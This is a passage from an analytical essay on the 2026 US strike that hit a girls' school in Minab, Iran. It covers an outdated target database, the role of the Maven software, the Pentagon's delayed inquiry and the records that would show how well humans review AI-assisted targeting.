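A compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy stands next to the school. Within days of the strike, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) found signs that a precision strike on the compound had included the school, possibly because of outdated information. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided and had not gone astray. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* identified one of them as a type of Tomahawk, a US cruise missile. So the missiles very probably hit where they were aimed, and the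 error was in the choice of target.

The most detailed account of that error comes from Bloomberg, as relayed by the Russian state news site Vesti in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026). Years before the war, an intelligence analyst studying possible targets noticed that the site in Minab, still listed as military in official records, had become a school. The analyst noted the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database from which the US military picks targets, so the information never reached commanders.

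If this is right, the phrase "ignored warnings", used in many press reports, is slightly misleading for this note, because the people who approved the strike may never have seen it. Military software has concentrated on recording what experts know, and in Minab that part apparently worked, since an expert had noticed the important fact and recorded it digitally. The failure came afterwards, when the note did not reach the place where a later user would look.

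Maven's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published findings that would confirm this. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

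All three could be right. Software can recommend the site from an old record, as its designers intended, and an officer can then approve it. Whether the software was at fault depends on what it was supposed to do. It may have done its job if that was only to combine the records it received, but if it was also supposed to warn that nobody had confirmed a building's use for years, either it failed or the Pentagon never asked for such a warning. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely request features to prevent civilian harm and so do not get them.

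More time on the day would not necessarily have helped, because an officer who spent an hour on the official entry for the Minab site would still have read the same wrong description. The officer needed a source independent of that entry, such as a recent satellite image or the school's own website, which Reuters found had been visible online for years. Planners could have made this check in the weeks before the war, since the building was fixed. Checking 1,000 fixed sites at six minutes each takes 100 hours, less than three working weeks for one person.

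This makes Minab a different kind of failure from the shooting down of Flight 655. Captain Rogers had under four minutes to judge an approaching aircraft. The people who put the school on a target list probably had much longer, although the officers who approved the strike that morning may have had very little time. Lewis observes that long before AI, civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that software which copies existing procedures can speed up the same mistake. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

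*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN) reports that the Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but delayed a related intelligence review. By June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In July, members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

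A UN mission has since put the death toll at 157 and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. As of 26 November, nearly nine months after the attack, the Pentagon had not released its findings. In 1988, the navy published most of its inquiry into Flight 655 within two months, including what individual operators had selected on their consoles.

### Which records would show more?

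A person apparently gave the final order in each of these cases, but that is not much evidence about human judgement. The decisions that most affected civilians came earlier, when officials loosened the rules in Somalia, commanders set limits on civilian deaths in Gaza, and somebody left an old entry in a database of Iranian targets. An officer reviewing a single strike could not easily undo any of these decisions. Investigators who examine only the final approval will miss most of the human choices, including bad ones that AI did not influence.

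The most basic record missing about the approvals is a list of which strikes used AI and for what. The list would distinguish strikes in which software drew a box round a truck in an image from those in which it selected a house to bomb. Researchers could then redo the Somali comparison properly, matching strikes with and without AI by month, region and rules in force.

Recording the time spent on each decision would also help, but only if the record showed how difficult each case was. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm that a missile launcher is still where it was five minutes ago, but far too little to decide whether an unknown man belongs to an armed group. The record should also separate time spent reading original sources from time rereading the software's summary.

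A low rejection rate can reflect good advice or careless approval. An army could find out which by planting errors, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. The low rate would be reassuring if reviewers in an exercise caught 17 of 20 planted errors, but not if they caught three. Planting errors among real targets would be more realistic but dangerous, because a fault in the procedure could lead to a strike on an invented target.

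Recorded reasons would show what the person had understood if they were specific. "Valid military target" could describe every site on the list. For the school in Minab, a useful entry would have named the evidence that the building was military, the date of that evidence and the last person to confirm it. Just entering the date might have prompted someone to look for a newer image. The record should also include how many civilian deaths the officer expected and how the software had estimated that number, so that investigators could compare it with the number who died.

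Ukraine may have some of the best evidence, because its forces have used AI drones and digital maps that merge drone video with other reports through years of heavy fighting. Public accounts cover speed much more than what operators decide. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The word "familiar" suggests that Ukrainians have met the problem before, but it doesn't show how often, or whether their crews usually catch it.

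Armed forces have good reasons to keep targets and sources secret, but they could still give the full records to inspectors or parliamentary committees with security clearance. They could also publish totals such as the median review time, the share of recommendations rejected and the number of strikes on sites that nobody had recently confirmed. The Pentagon has instead cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, Turse (2026) reported in July in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*.
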